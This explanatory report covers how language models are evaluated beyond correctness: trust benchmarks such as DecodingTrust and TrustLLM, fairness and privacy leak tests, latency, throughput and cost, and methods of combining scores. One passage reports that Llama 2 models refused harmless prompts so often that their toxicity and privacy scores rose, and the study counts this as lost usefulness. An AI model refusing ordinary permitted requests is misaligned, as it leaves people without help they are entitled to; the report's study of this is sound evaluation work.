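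An experiment with examples in the prompt gives better evidence of a trade-off because its test set was balanced. Wang and colleagues gave the models 32 examples of people and their incomes, then asked about new people. When high incomes were equally common among the men and women in the examples, GPT-4 was 72% accurate and had a DPD of 0.10. When all the men in the examples had high incomes and none of the women did, its accuracy rose to 79% and its DPD to 0.28. GPT-3.5 changed in the same direction on both measures, so a developer who tried several prompts and kept the most accurate one would have chosen the least fair prompt.

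With 16 balanced examples, GPT-4's DPD fell from 0.71 to 0.38 and GPT-3.5's from 0.46 to 0.25, while accuracy dropped by several points. Wang and colleagues conclude that 16 examples are enough to make the predictions fairer. However, the results with examples do not fit the formula above, so they probably come from a more balanced test set than the results without examples. On a more balanced set, GPT-3.5's DPD without examples was 0.31, and a fall from 0.31 to 0.25 would be a modest improvement. GPT-4's improvement may also be smaller than it appears.

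### Two kinds of privacy leak

A model can reveal private information from its training data, which can harm anyone whose details appear there, including people who have never used a chatbot. It can also reveal something a person said earlier in a conversation, which can harm users and the people they write about.

To test for leaks of training data, evaluators need private details that the model has probably seen. Wang and colleagues used emails from Enron, an American energy company, because other developers had trained models on them. They had about 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses. In one version of the test, they gave the model the text just before an address and checked whether it produced the right address. GPT-3.5 did so in up to 5.2% of cases and GPT-4 in up to 4.0%.

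In another version, the prompt gave only a person's name, sometimes after a few examples of other people's names and email addresses. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the prompt also included the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. With five examples and one wording of the prompt, GPT-4 produced the right address 48.2% of the time when the domain was included and 0.3% when it wasn't. Wang and colleagues describe the general difference as about 100-fold.

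Most of that increase comes from the evaluators supplying part of the answer. Without the domain, GPT-4 got the part before the @ right 20.7% of the time but almost never got the domain right. When given the domain, it got the first part right 48.3% of the time. Some of those successes may not come from memory, because many organisations build addresses from people's names, and a few examples from the same domain can reveal the pattern. Wang and colleagues left out Enron's own addresses for this reason, but other organisations have patterns too. Testing the models on names that could not have been in their training data would have shown how often guessing works.

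Evaluators can test for leaks from a conversation using invented secrets, which makes the results easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues told the models to protect personal information, put details such as a phone number into the conversation, and then asked for them. They did this 100 times for each of 18 types of information. GPT-4 protected all 18 types, while GPT-3.5 revealed several, including passwords. When the prompt included three examples of an assistant revealing such details, both models revealed every type.

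Small changes of wording also affected the results. In one test, someone told the model news about another person, such as a divorce or an exam failure. GPT-4 sometimes passed the news on when the person had shared it "confidentially", but not when they had shared it "in confidence". When asked whether it would be appropriate to pass the news on, neither model revealed it in any of 100 tries. A privacy score based on a single wording could therefore be far too good or far too bad.

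For the advice office, the risk of a model revealing personal details from a conversation arises mainly if several people share one chat, one memory or one set of files. If each client has a separate conversation, it contains nobody else's phone number for the model to reveal. Neither test covers the office's other worry, that the company behind the model stores and uses the conversations. The office would have to read the contract to find out what the company may do with them.

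### How the results become scores

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues reduce each perspective to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and apply the same method to six small open-weight models. These are some of the results:

| Perspective | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47.0 | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 87.0 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | 56.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
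| Out-of-distribution robustness | 73.6 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | 81.3 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| Privacy | 70.1 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 |

For toxicity, DecodingTrust takes the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations of each opening, averages these scores over all openings and both kinds of instructions, and subtracts the result from the maximum. GPT-4's score of 41 is therefore the average of about 76 under ordinary instructions and 6.5 under misleading ones. This average is relevant to almost nobody. The 76 matters most to the office if only trusted advisers can write the instructions, but the 6.5 matters a great deal if strangers can influence the instructions.

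The stereotype score averages how often the model declines to agree with stereotyped statements under three kinds of instructions. GPT-4 scored 99 with ordinary instructions, 93 with instructions that permitted offensive statements, and 40 with instructions to be biased against a group. The machine ethics score combines the accuracy of the model's moral judgements with its resistance to misleading prompts and excuses. The robustness scores are mostly averages of the model's accuracy on altered texts or with unusual examples.

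For privacy, the score is 100 minus a weighted average of the leakage rates. The appendix weights training data at 0.4, and personal details in conversations and confidential news at 0.3 each. GPT-4 would score 67.2 with these weights, but its published score of 66.1 weights the three results equally. Its fairness score also differs from the average of its listed components, which is 60.4. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall results, but they could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

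A more serious weakness of the fairness score is that a model can get a perfect score by giving everyone the same answer. The score is 100 × (1 − the average DPD), and identical answers make the DPD zero. In the legal-aid example, accepting all 200 applicants would produce a fairness score of 100 and an accuracy of 50%. Four of the six small models scored exactly 100 for fairness, probably for this reason. Wang and colleagues warn that a high fairness score can indicate poor predictive ability. Readers should therefore consider fairness and accuracy on the same task together.

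### The limits of DecodingTrust

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to guess which texts and events would be new to the models, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. They also acknowledge that toxicity, bias, ethics and fairness involve subjective judgements, and they leave it to later research to compare their measures with people's own views.

Some of Wang and colleagues' choices are open to dispute. GPT-4 agreed with the statement "Women have HIV" in 17% of tries, which they counted as bias, but a reader can take the sentence to mean that some women have HIV, which is true. In the ethics tests, the models often accepted a wrong action if the text added that it was only imagined or never happened. They regard this as a potential ethical threat, though many people would say that imagining a theft is not as bad as committing one. They also count harm to oneself as immoral,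 so a model that treats a suicide as a tragedy instead of a wrong would lose points.

Perspective API, the automated toxicity grader, adds another uncertainty. Wang and colleagues mention its known imperfections and possible demographic biases, but they rely on it because earlier research found that its ratings generally agree with people's. It rates the language of a text rather than the harm the text does. If a tenant asks for an accurate summary of her landlord's abusive messages, a good answer may have to repeat some of the abuse.

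The results are also old. Both models date from March 2023, and running the whole suite on GPT-4 cost about $9,000 at the time, which discourages people from repeating it for every update. Anyone can download and reuse the test data from the DecodingTrust website, *Comprehensive Assessment of Trustworthiness in GPT Models*, so developers may have trained on these questions since. A good score for a 2026 model would therefore be weaker evidence than the same score was in 2023. Wang and colleagues foresaw this problem and planned to keep newly generated prompts private.

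Products may also behave better than the bare models inside them. Microsoft Research, one of the organisations behind the project, reports in its summary, *DecodingTrust*, that Microsoft's product teams confirmed the flaws did not affect its services for customers at the time, partly because finished applications add their own safeguards. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but the general point is sound and also applies to correctness scores. The office needs to know how the service it buys behaves with all its filters and instructions in place.

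None of DecodingTrust's eight perspectives covers naturalness or speed. By default, DecodingTrust counts a refusal of a harmless classification task as a wrong answer, but none of the eight scores shows separately how often a model refuses harmless requests. Llama 2 7B Chat scored better than GPT-4 on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. Its eight scores also add up to a higher total, 598 against 554, although it was a far weaker model for most work.

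### TrustLLM and tests that change

In 2024, Sun, Huang and colleagues published a larger study, *TrustLLM*, which tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. It defines trustworthiness more broadly than Wang and colleagues do, with eight dimensions, but tests only six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It has no benchmark for the other two, transparency and accountability.

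Sun and colleagues found that trustworthiness and usefulness generally rise together. For example, models that were better at identifying stereotypes also rejected stereotyped statements more reliably. This supports using correctness as a rough guide across a wide range of models, though identifying stereotypes is partly a test of knowledge. The best model, GPT-4, recognised stereotypes with only 65% accuracy. Some models also leaked addresses from the Enron emails.

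Sun and colleagues also offer an explanation for some of Llama 2's high scores in DecodingTrust. The developer made the Llama 2 models so cautious that they mistook harmless prompts for harmful ones and declined to answer. A model that declines to answer will not say anything offensive or reveal an address, so frequent false refusals can improve its scores for toxicity and privacy. Sun and colleagues regard these refusals as a loss of usefulness.

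Some of the same researchers later tried to solve the problem of fixed tests. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrustGen, a system that makes new test questions each time someone runs it, so developers can't train on them in advance. One part gathers new material, for instance from the web, another turns it into test cases, and a third varies the wording so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. However, scores from different dates are harder to compare, because a change could come from the questions rather than the model.

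Huang and colleagues applied TrustGen to models from 2024 and found smaller differences between the leading ones than earlier studies had, generally under 10 points. Some open-weight models matched or beat closed ones. However, the published summary gives most language models the same figure for fairness as for privacy, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, and the overall averages include both columns. The summary therefore can't be used to compare these models on fairness or privacy.

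Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, describe DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as valuable snapshots of one point in time and add that neither tests explainability, meaning how well people can understand why a model gave an answer. Their review covers the 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology. Fairness was a topic every year, with 30 papers in all, but only nine dealt with privacy, six of them from 2023. They also mention a study of a method for adapting models to a task with less computation than full retraining. Accuracy stayed close to that of full retraining, but the effect on fairness varied by group, and in some settings the method amplified existing bias.

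### Fairness in newer models

The income task treats language models as yes-or-no classifiers, while newer studies look at work that companies actually give them. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examines software that grades how well call-centre staff handled their calls. It measures the counterfactual flip rate, the share of judgements that change when only details linked to a person's identity change. Unlike the group measures above, this rate compares each case with an altered copy of itself and doesn't require two groups with similar records.

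Across 18 models and real call transcripts, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Larger models generally did better. Among four models with similar accuracy, however, the flip rate varied considerably:

| Model | Accuracy | Judgements that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.5% | 10.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 10.6% |

A company that chose GPT-4o over GPT-5 mini for its two extra points of accuracy would get about a third more judgements that depend on someone's identity. HELM measured fairness as accuracy on reworded questions, so its finding that accuracy and fairness rise together doesn't rule out this problem. Models sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, so an evaluator should also measure how often that happens and treat only the flip rate above that baseline as a sign of unfairness.

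*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses repeated runs to test six recent models on BBQ, the set of questions about social bias. It looks at people who belong to two groups at once, such as older women, because averages over one attribute can hide unfairness to them. If a model accepted 60% of young men and 60% of older women, but only 40% of older men and 40% of young women, the average for each sex and each age group would be 50%, given equal numbers in each combination. The DPD for sex or age alone would then be zero.

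Images can introduce further bias because a model can react to a person's appearance even when no one mentions it. *FairLens* (2026) tests eight models that accept images, including GPT-5.2. It uses the demographic parity difference to compare how often a model picks an unfavourable answer, such as "Suspect" in a legal question or "No" to a job interview, for people of different groups. It also counts cases in which the model assigns someone a profession or status when the right answer is "Cannot tell".

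Free text is harder to test because there is no acceptance rate to compare. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of models that answer library users' questions, uses a simple program to predict each user's group from the model's answers. If the predictions are better than chance, the model must be writing differently for different groups. The audit then looks for the words that indicate the user's group, and counts a word only if it at least doubles or halves the odds that the user belongs to a given group.

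The method can raise false alarms. The audit did not remove users' names from the answers, so the program might recognise a group only because an answer began with "Dear Fatima". The method can also miss real unfairness, since two answers may use similar words even though one gives worse advice. The audit describes the method as a first screen, not a sufficient test of equitable service. The advice office's next step would be to have a housing adviser compare answers to identical enquiries sent under different names.

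### Privacy in newer models

More capable models are not clearly better at protecting privacy. In aiXamine, privacy scores fell from one generation to the next in most of the model families compared. Newer models also advise people on protecting their own privacy, which requires knowledge more than the ability to keep information confidential.

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice with 450 questions based on Reddit posts about hacked accounts, scams, harassment and similar problems. In one, a person wants YouTube to remove a video of them posted without their consent. Experts wrote a rubric for each question, and an LLM judge scored five answers per question from each of 18 models. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.85.

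The models averaged 82%, and the best, GPT-5.0, reached 87%. These scores are less impressive than they sound because a response also earns points for every harmful or false statement it avoids. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' sample rubric, a response can earn 13 points for including useful facts and 8 for avoiding two false statements, so an empty answer would get 8 of the 21 points for content, or 38%.

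The bad answers matter more than the average score, because good advice given to other people doesn't help someone who is hiding from a violent partner and gets a bad answer. About one answer in ten scored below 65%, and for the weakest model more than one in three did. Newer versions are not reliably better. Within most model families, scores changed by no more than three points between versions, and some fell.

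Good advice about privacy also doesn't show that a model will keep information private. A model could tell a tenant how to keep her new address secret and still give the address to the next person who asks. The office can test for such leaks by putting an invented client's address into the shared files and asking for it from an account that shouldn't have access. If 100 differently worded attempts all fail to get the address, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 3%, so an office that holds the addresses of people in danger should not give the model access to those addresses at all.

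## Latency, throughput and cost

A correctness score doesn't show how long a model takes to answer or what the answer costs. An advice office that picks the most accurate model on its shortlist could find it too slow for advisers to use when a tenant phones with a question about a lease.

### What the user waits for

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an English token averages about three quarters of a word. Most chatbots show each token as soon as the model produces it, so users see both how long the text takes to start and how fast it then arrives.

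Developers and researchers often use different definitions for these delays. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, proposed a common set in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. The draft has expired, but its main terms are the usual ones. The time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token. The time per output token is the average gap between the tokens after that. For an answer of *n* tokens,

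$$\text{total latency} = \text{time to first token} + (n-1) \times \text{time per output token}$$

If the first token arrives after half a second and 300 more follow at 20 milliseconds each, the whole answer takes 6.5 seconds. Gaikwad calculates that 50 milliseconds per token is already about 900 words a minute. Few people read that fast, so a higher speed helps a reader less than it helps a program that needs the complete answer before it can continue.

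Averages hide the longest waits, which engineers call tail latency. They usually measure it by the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. In an example from the documentation for AIPerf, NVIDIA's tool for testing such systems, 100 simultaneous users waited 2.1 seconds on average, while the 99th percentile was 3.6 seconds. If slow requests occur independently, an adviser who sends 50 requests a day has about a 40% chance of at least one wait beyond the 99th percentile. Gaikwad recommends at least 1,000 measurements to estimate that percentile, so trying a chatbot a dozen times reveals almost nothing about its tail latency.

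### Batching and Little's law

Providers raise throughput, measured in tokens or requests per second across all users, by processing requests in batches. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes most of the time. With batching, they can read the parameters once to produce a token for every request in the batch.

Suppose each step takes 10 milliseconds to read the model's weights from memory, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each request in the batch. A single user gets a token every 10.1 milliseconds, or about 99 tokens a second. With 100 users, each step takes 20 milliseconds, so each user gets 50 tokens a second and the machine produces 5,000. Each user's text arrives about half as fast, but total output is about 50 times as high.

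Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes test results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, that show the same trade-off:

| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, whole system | 804 | 48,929 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 161 | 32 |
| First token, 90th percentile | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

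A vendor could truthfully advertise nearly 49,000 tokens a second for a system on which one user in ten waits more than nine seconds for the first word. However, if the rack costs the same to run with five requests as with 1,536, each token costs about 61 times as much with five. Nexithon Technologies recommends that buyers compare goodput, which counts only output delivered within a stated time limit.

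A provider can work out how many requests it must handle at once from Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

$$L = \lambda W$$

*L* is the average number of requests in progress, *λ* is the average number arriving per second, and *W* is the average number of seconds each one spends in the system. If 10 requests arrive each second and each takes 24 seconds, 240 are in progress on average. If each took 4 seconds, the average would be 40.

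The law holds for averages over a long period, provided the system keeps up with incoming requests. A provider that could process only 160 requests at once at that speed would finish about 6.7 a second. If 10 arrived each second, the queue would grow by 200 requests a minute. The provider could put more requests into each batch, but this would slow every answer, raising *W* and therefore the number of requests in progress.

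### Accuracy bought with hidden text

Reasoning models generate text before they answer, and users usually see little or none of it. This text often improves accuracy on hard problems, because the model can work in steps and check its results, but it delays the answer. At 75 tokens a second, 1,500 hidden tokens take 20 seconds, and a 300-token answer takes another 4. The request therefore takes 24 seconds instead of 4, and the provider must handle six times as many requests at once.

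The hidden text also raises the cost, since providers normally charge for hidden tokens as they do for visible ones. At the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, the visible answer costs 1.5 cents and the hidden text costs 7.5 cents.

For a reasoning model, the time to first token can be misleading, because the first token may belong to the hidden text. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and services, therefore also measures the time to the first token of the answer itself. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives these figures for the lowest and highest of the model's reasoning settings:

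| | Low | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first answer token | 3.3 seconds | 267 seconds |
| Time per benchmark task | 3.6 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Cost per benchmark task | $1.42 | $6.24 |

At the 39 tokens a second measured for the highest setting, the model could generate about 10,000 hidden tokens in 267 seconds. That setting scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results. The next setting down scored 55 in the company's comparison and took about half as long per task.

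The last few points of accuracy can be very expensive. GPT-5.2 Pro, an older OpenAI model, solved 54.2% of the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 52.9% at $1.90, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Over 1,000 puzzles, Pro would solve 13 more and cost $13,820 more, or about $1,060 for each additional solution. A chemist looking for a drug might find that worth the price, but the advice office would do better to leave a few questions to its staff.

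A time limit can even reverse the order of two models. Take a fast model that gets 80% of questions right, always within 5 seconds, and a reasoning model that gets 90% right but sometimes needs a minute. Counting only the correct answers that arrive in time might give:

| Time limit | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 80% | 15% |
| 20 seconds | 80% | 55% |
| 60 seconds | 80% | 90% |

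A benchmark without a time limit would report only the last row. Cost limits work the same way, so readers can judge practical use from a correctness score only if they also know how much time and money the model was allowed.

More accurate models aren't always slower. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from OpenAI's own simulations, but reporting them with the scores at least lets buyers see that the newer model improved on both.

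### Which tasks can absorb a delay

A twenty-second wait for a model's response doesn't matter for work that runs overnight, and it hardly matters for a letter that would otherwise take an evening to write. But it makes the model unusable for spoken conversation and for completing lines of code, however accurate its answers are. Most callers would assume the call had dropped, and a programmer would have typed the line herself before the suggestion appeared.

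Delays also add up when one step depends on another. If an AI agent makes 50 requests in sequence and each takes 24 seconds, the job takes 20 minutes. That is acceptable for a report due tomorrow but not for rebooking a passenger whose train leaves in ten minutes.

In experiments, people have not always preferred the fastest reply. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that started answering after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text appeared at the same pace for everyone. Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second group also found the answers slightly less useful than the 9-second group did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the model was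 thinking.

The delay did not significantly change how many prompts people sent, but the participants were paid to finish three set tasks and had little reason to leave. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied people who were free to stop, using 324,029 conversations from compar:IA, the French Ministry of Culture's counterpart to Chatbot Arena. Hard questions take longer to answer, so simply comparing slow and fast replies would mix the effect of waiting with the effect of difficulty. The researchers instead looked at days when a provider was congested, which slowed its answers for reasons unrelated to the visitor's question.

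Each time the wait doubled, the chance that a visitor asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the faster conversations, typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, and visitors continued about equally often across that range. In a separate set of 4.4 million ordinary ChatGPT replies, where the median wait was 6 seconds, people also continued less often after slower replies, but most of the drop came between the fastest tenth and the next tenth. Tolerance for waiting apparently depends on what users have come to expect. Neither result shows the value of the lost questions, since some people stop because they have what they need.

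Preference votes did not reveal this drawback. Answers that took longer to write won about as often as others, and a delay that slows both answers can't affect which of them wins. Votes did depend on how the text appeared. A stored answer shown all at once won 29% of the votes that picked a winner, compared with 57% when visitors watched the same text being written word by word. Chen and colleagues warn against adding delays to impress users, because extra waiting brought no detectable gain in votes.

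People are probably less patient when they talk to a model aloud. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which 54 participants talked with virtual characters that replied after different delays. Thirty-one preferred a character that took 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked one that took 6.5 seconds. Both delays are shorter than the wait that made chatbot answers seem more thoughtful in Tan and colleagues' experiment, so a latency limit suited to written advice would be far too long for a telephone line.

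### Speed with an accuracy floor

MLPerf Inference is a benchmark for comparing systems that run AI models. It comes from MLCommons, a consortium of more than 125 organisations. Companies run the same model on their own equipment and report the throughput. They must keep latency within set limits and accuracy above a minimum. Without the accuracy minimum, they could win by making the model faster but less accurate.

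MLCommons (2026) sets these limits for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at the 99th percentile:

| Scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 2 seconds | 15 milliseconds (67 tokens a second) |
| Server | 3 seconds | 80 milliseconds (12.5 tokens a second) |

The system must also score at least 82.92% on AIME 2024, 74.95% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 84.68% on LiveCodeBench. Its average output length must be within 10% of a reference version's, so a company can't gain speed by cutting answers short. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the minimum is 99% of its score at standard numerical precision.

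Latency limits greatly reduce throughput. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that its GB300 system, running DeepSeek-R1, produced 5,842 tokens a second per chip with no latency limit and 2,907 under the server latency limits. A buyer who planned a chat service from the first figure would need about twice as many chips as expected.

MLPerf's accuracy and speed figures for GPT-OSS also come from different tasks. MLCommons tests accuracy on difficult problems with high reasoning effort, but measures speed on summaries of medical articles with low effort. It also runs an accuracy check under the speed settings, but the figures don't show that a system can solve competition mathematics within two seconds. Even strict limits per token may allow a long wait before any visible text appears. If the first token belongs to the hidden text, a system that takes 15 milliseconds per token would meet both limits while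 the user waited more than 22 seconds for 1,500 hidden tokens.

A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, sends requests over a network to a running service, as a customer's program would. MLCommons repeats the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests and plots total throughput against speed per user. The chart shows only measured combinations, because performance can collapse between two points when memory runs out. The Vera Rubin figures above come from the benchmark's first full version, published in November 2026. An office that expects 30 simultaneous users could look up the result for that number instead of using the record, which was set with 1,536.

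### One model at several speeds

How long a user waits depends on the model, the chips and software that run it, and how many customers the provider has sharing them. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that better software alone raised throughput 2.7-fold on the same hardware. Measured speeds for the same model can also vary. Artificial Analysis has listed GPT-6 Astra's highest setting at 39, 45 and 52 tokens a second on different pages, presumably because it measured them at different times.

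Measured speed also depends on which parts of the system the test includes. Gaikwad distinguishes the bare model from the service around it, which adds queues, security checks and safety filters, and from complete applications, which also search documents or use other tools. MLPerf Inference mostly measures what equipment can achieve when its manufacturer runs it. Artificial Analysis tests services that customers can buy, so its figures are closer to what the advice office would experience, though the office's own connection and documents could still slow responses.

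Providers can make a model faster by changing the model itself, commonly through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 50 at 4 bits, so the chips have much less to read for each token. However, 4 bits can represent only 16 values, and rounding the parameters slightly changes the probability of each next token. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen. But if "must" had a probability of 41% and "may" had 40%, a small shift could reverse their order, and the model would base the rest of a paragraph about a tenant's duties on the wrong word.

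Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) measures how much accuracy models lose through such changes. The company ran six open-weight models on its own equipment, then gave the same tests of tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents to 103 services that offer these models. Twenty-four scored significantly lower than the company's own copy of the same model. Chance alone would account for only two or three at the usual 95% level. Possible causes include quantization, limits that providers set on the length of answers, and software faults.

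The other 79 services may not have preserved the model's accuracy. The margin of error on the combined score averages 4.3 points either way, so a loss of two or three points could go unnoticed. A published correctness score may therefore describe a more accurate version of the model than the one a customer gets, so the cheapest or fastest provider is worth testing separately.

### Whether falling prices settle the matter

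One reply is that time and cost limits are temporary, because any given level of performance soon becomes cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. In November 2026, roughly two months after GPT-6 Astra's release, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

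The reply is largely right for simple tasks that models already do well. A thousand questions a month would cost the office $300 at 30 cents each, or 40 cents at 0.04 cents each, and the office can decide whether it can afford that without a benchmark.

The rate of decline varies widely between tasks, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on a harder set. The cost fell unusually fast on the science test, by about 750-fold in a year and a half, compared with about 47-fold at a rate of 13-fold a year. A low price for a particular score doesn't guarantee a low price for useful work, because developers can train a small model to do well on familiar kinds of test questions.

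Buyers who want the best model have not seen prices fall in the same way. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Price per token is an incomplete measure of cost, however, and Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task. But the most expensive model in Artificial Analysis' June 2026 comparison cost $3.25 per task, and Astra's highest setting has since cost $6.24. These amounts are only roughly comparable because the company revised its set of tasks in between. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. This shortage limits how quickly providers can relieve congestion.

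Lower prices don't necessarily shorten waits. Processing requests in larger batches makes tokens cheaper but slower, and developers can use the savings to generate more hidden text, which adds to the wait. Faster chips and more concise models can help, as Astra's results on OSWorld suggest, but only if the provider uses those gains to respond faster.

Cheaper tokens make waiting a larger share of the total cost. If an adviser earns $30 an hour, a 20-second wait costs the office about 17 cents, while all 1,800 tokens cost 9 cents at Astra's price. If that price fell by a factor of 13, the tokens would cost less than a cent, but the wait would still cost about 17 cents.

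## Ways of combining correctness with other measures

Suppose the tenants' advice office has tested three shortlisted models on its own letters. Each model has a score for correctness and a second score that averages the other qualities the office's clients need, such as privacy and clear writing. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correctness | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.84 |
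| C | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The office can leave the scores in a table, set a minimum for each, add them up with weights, or discard only the models that another model beats on both scores. Any of the three models can rank first, depending on the method.

### Separate scores and minimums

A table of separate scores, like DecodingTrust's eight, loses no information and supports modest claims such as "A is better at housing law than B but worse at the rest". But two advisers can read the same table and recommend different models, and a vendor can quote whichever column suits its product. Longer tables make selective quoting easier. If an evaluator compared two equally good models on 20 unrelated measures, there would be a 64% chance of at least one difference that looked significant at the usual 95% level.

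Minimum scores do lead to a decision. If the office requires at least 0.82 on correctness and 0.75 on every other measure, only C qualifies. The office can then claim that C is good enough in every respect it measured. Minimums suit requirements that no other strength can make up for. For example, an office that holds the addresses of people in hiding can't accept more leaks in return for better prose.

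When models must meet a minimum score on each measure, a small measurement error can decide whether a model passes. On a 100-question test, a model that is right 82% of the time will miss a minimum of 80% about one time in four. Minimums also don't rank the models that pass, and if they are too strict, no model passes. Whoever sets them has a lot of influence over the result. For example, with minimums of 0.85 for correctness and 0.70 for each other measure, only model A would pass.

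### Weighted totals

A weighted total always produces a ranking. If correctness has weight *w*, the total is

$$w \times \text{correctness} + (1-w) \times \text{the rest}$$

| Weight on correctness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | **0.82** | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | **0.84** | 0.81 | 0.82 |

If model A leads model B by 0.10 on correctness but trails by 0.14 on the other measures, their ranking depends on how the two scores are weighted. Equal weights put B first, while weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on the rest put A first. The models tie when 0.10*w* = 0.14(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight on correctness, which gives a *w* of about 0.58. A total therefore supports only the claim that a model is best for someone with those weights. If a leaderboard publishes totals without the weights, readers can't tell whether its ranking applies to them.

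In a combined score, a high result on one measure can also make up for a low result on another. If two measures have equal weight, a model that scores 1.00 on one and 0.50 on the other gets the same 0.75 as a model that scores 0.75 on both. But if the 0.50 is the share of attempts in which the model keeps a client's address private, an office could not use that model, no matter how the measures were weighted.

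### Dynascore's exchange rates

Before adding up seconds, gigabytes and percentages, an evaluator has to convert them to a common unit. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, did this with exchange rates, as a traveller might convert several currencies into euros. Their website ranked models by a total called the Dynascore, which combined performance on the task with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. The calculation has five steps:

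1. Express each measure so that more is better. Memory used, for example, becomes memory saved out of 16 gigabytes.
2. Sort the models by performance.
3. For each pair of neighbours in this list, divide the difference in the other measure by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign.
4. Average the results. This average is the exchange rate, the amount of the other measure that is worth one point of performance.
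5. Divide each model's score on the measure by the exchange rate, which converts it into points of performance, and take a weighted average of all the measures.

In symbols, with *w* for the weight of a measure *M* and *e* for its exchange rate,

$$\text{Dynascore} = \sum_M w_M \, \frac{M}{e_M}$$

Performance has half the weight by default, and the other four measures share the rest equally.

On a test of recognising positive and negative opinions, DeBERTa scored 76.07 for performance and saved 11.20 gigabytes, while RoBERTa, next on the list, scored 73.74 and saved 11.86. RoBERTa therefore saved 0.66 gigabytes more but scored 2.33 points lower, a rate of 0.28 gigabytes per point. The average rate across all six pairs of adjacent models on the list is about 2.4 gigabytes per point.

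Most of that average comes from one pair, RoBERTa and T5, which were only 0.54 points apart in performance but 4.9 gigabytes apart in memory, a rate of 9.1 gigabytes per point. Without T5, the average would drop to about 0.7, and each gigabyte saved would be worth 3.6 times as many points. The value of memory to a user surely doesn't depend on whether somebody submitted T5. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a Dynascore changes as models are added, and they intend the default rates only as a starting point that users can adjust. When the researchers shifted weight from performance to speed and memory, FastText rose from last place to third, ahead of T5, although its performance was 53 and T5's was 73.

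At the bottom of the list, the default total also placed a program that always gave the most common answer above FastText, which performed far better on the task. The program scored 100 for both fairness and robustness because changing a name or adding a typo never changed its answer. Ma and colleagues worried that their measure might give people "a false sense of fairness" but thought an imperfect measure was better than none.

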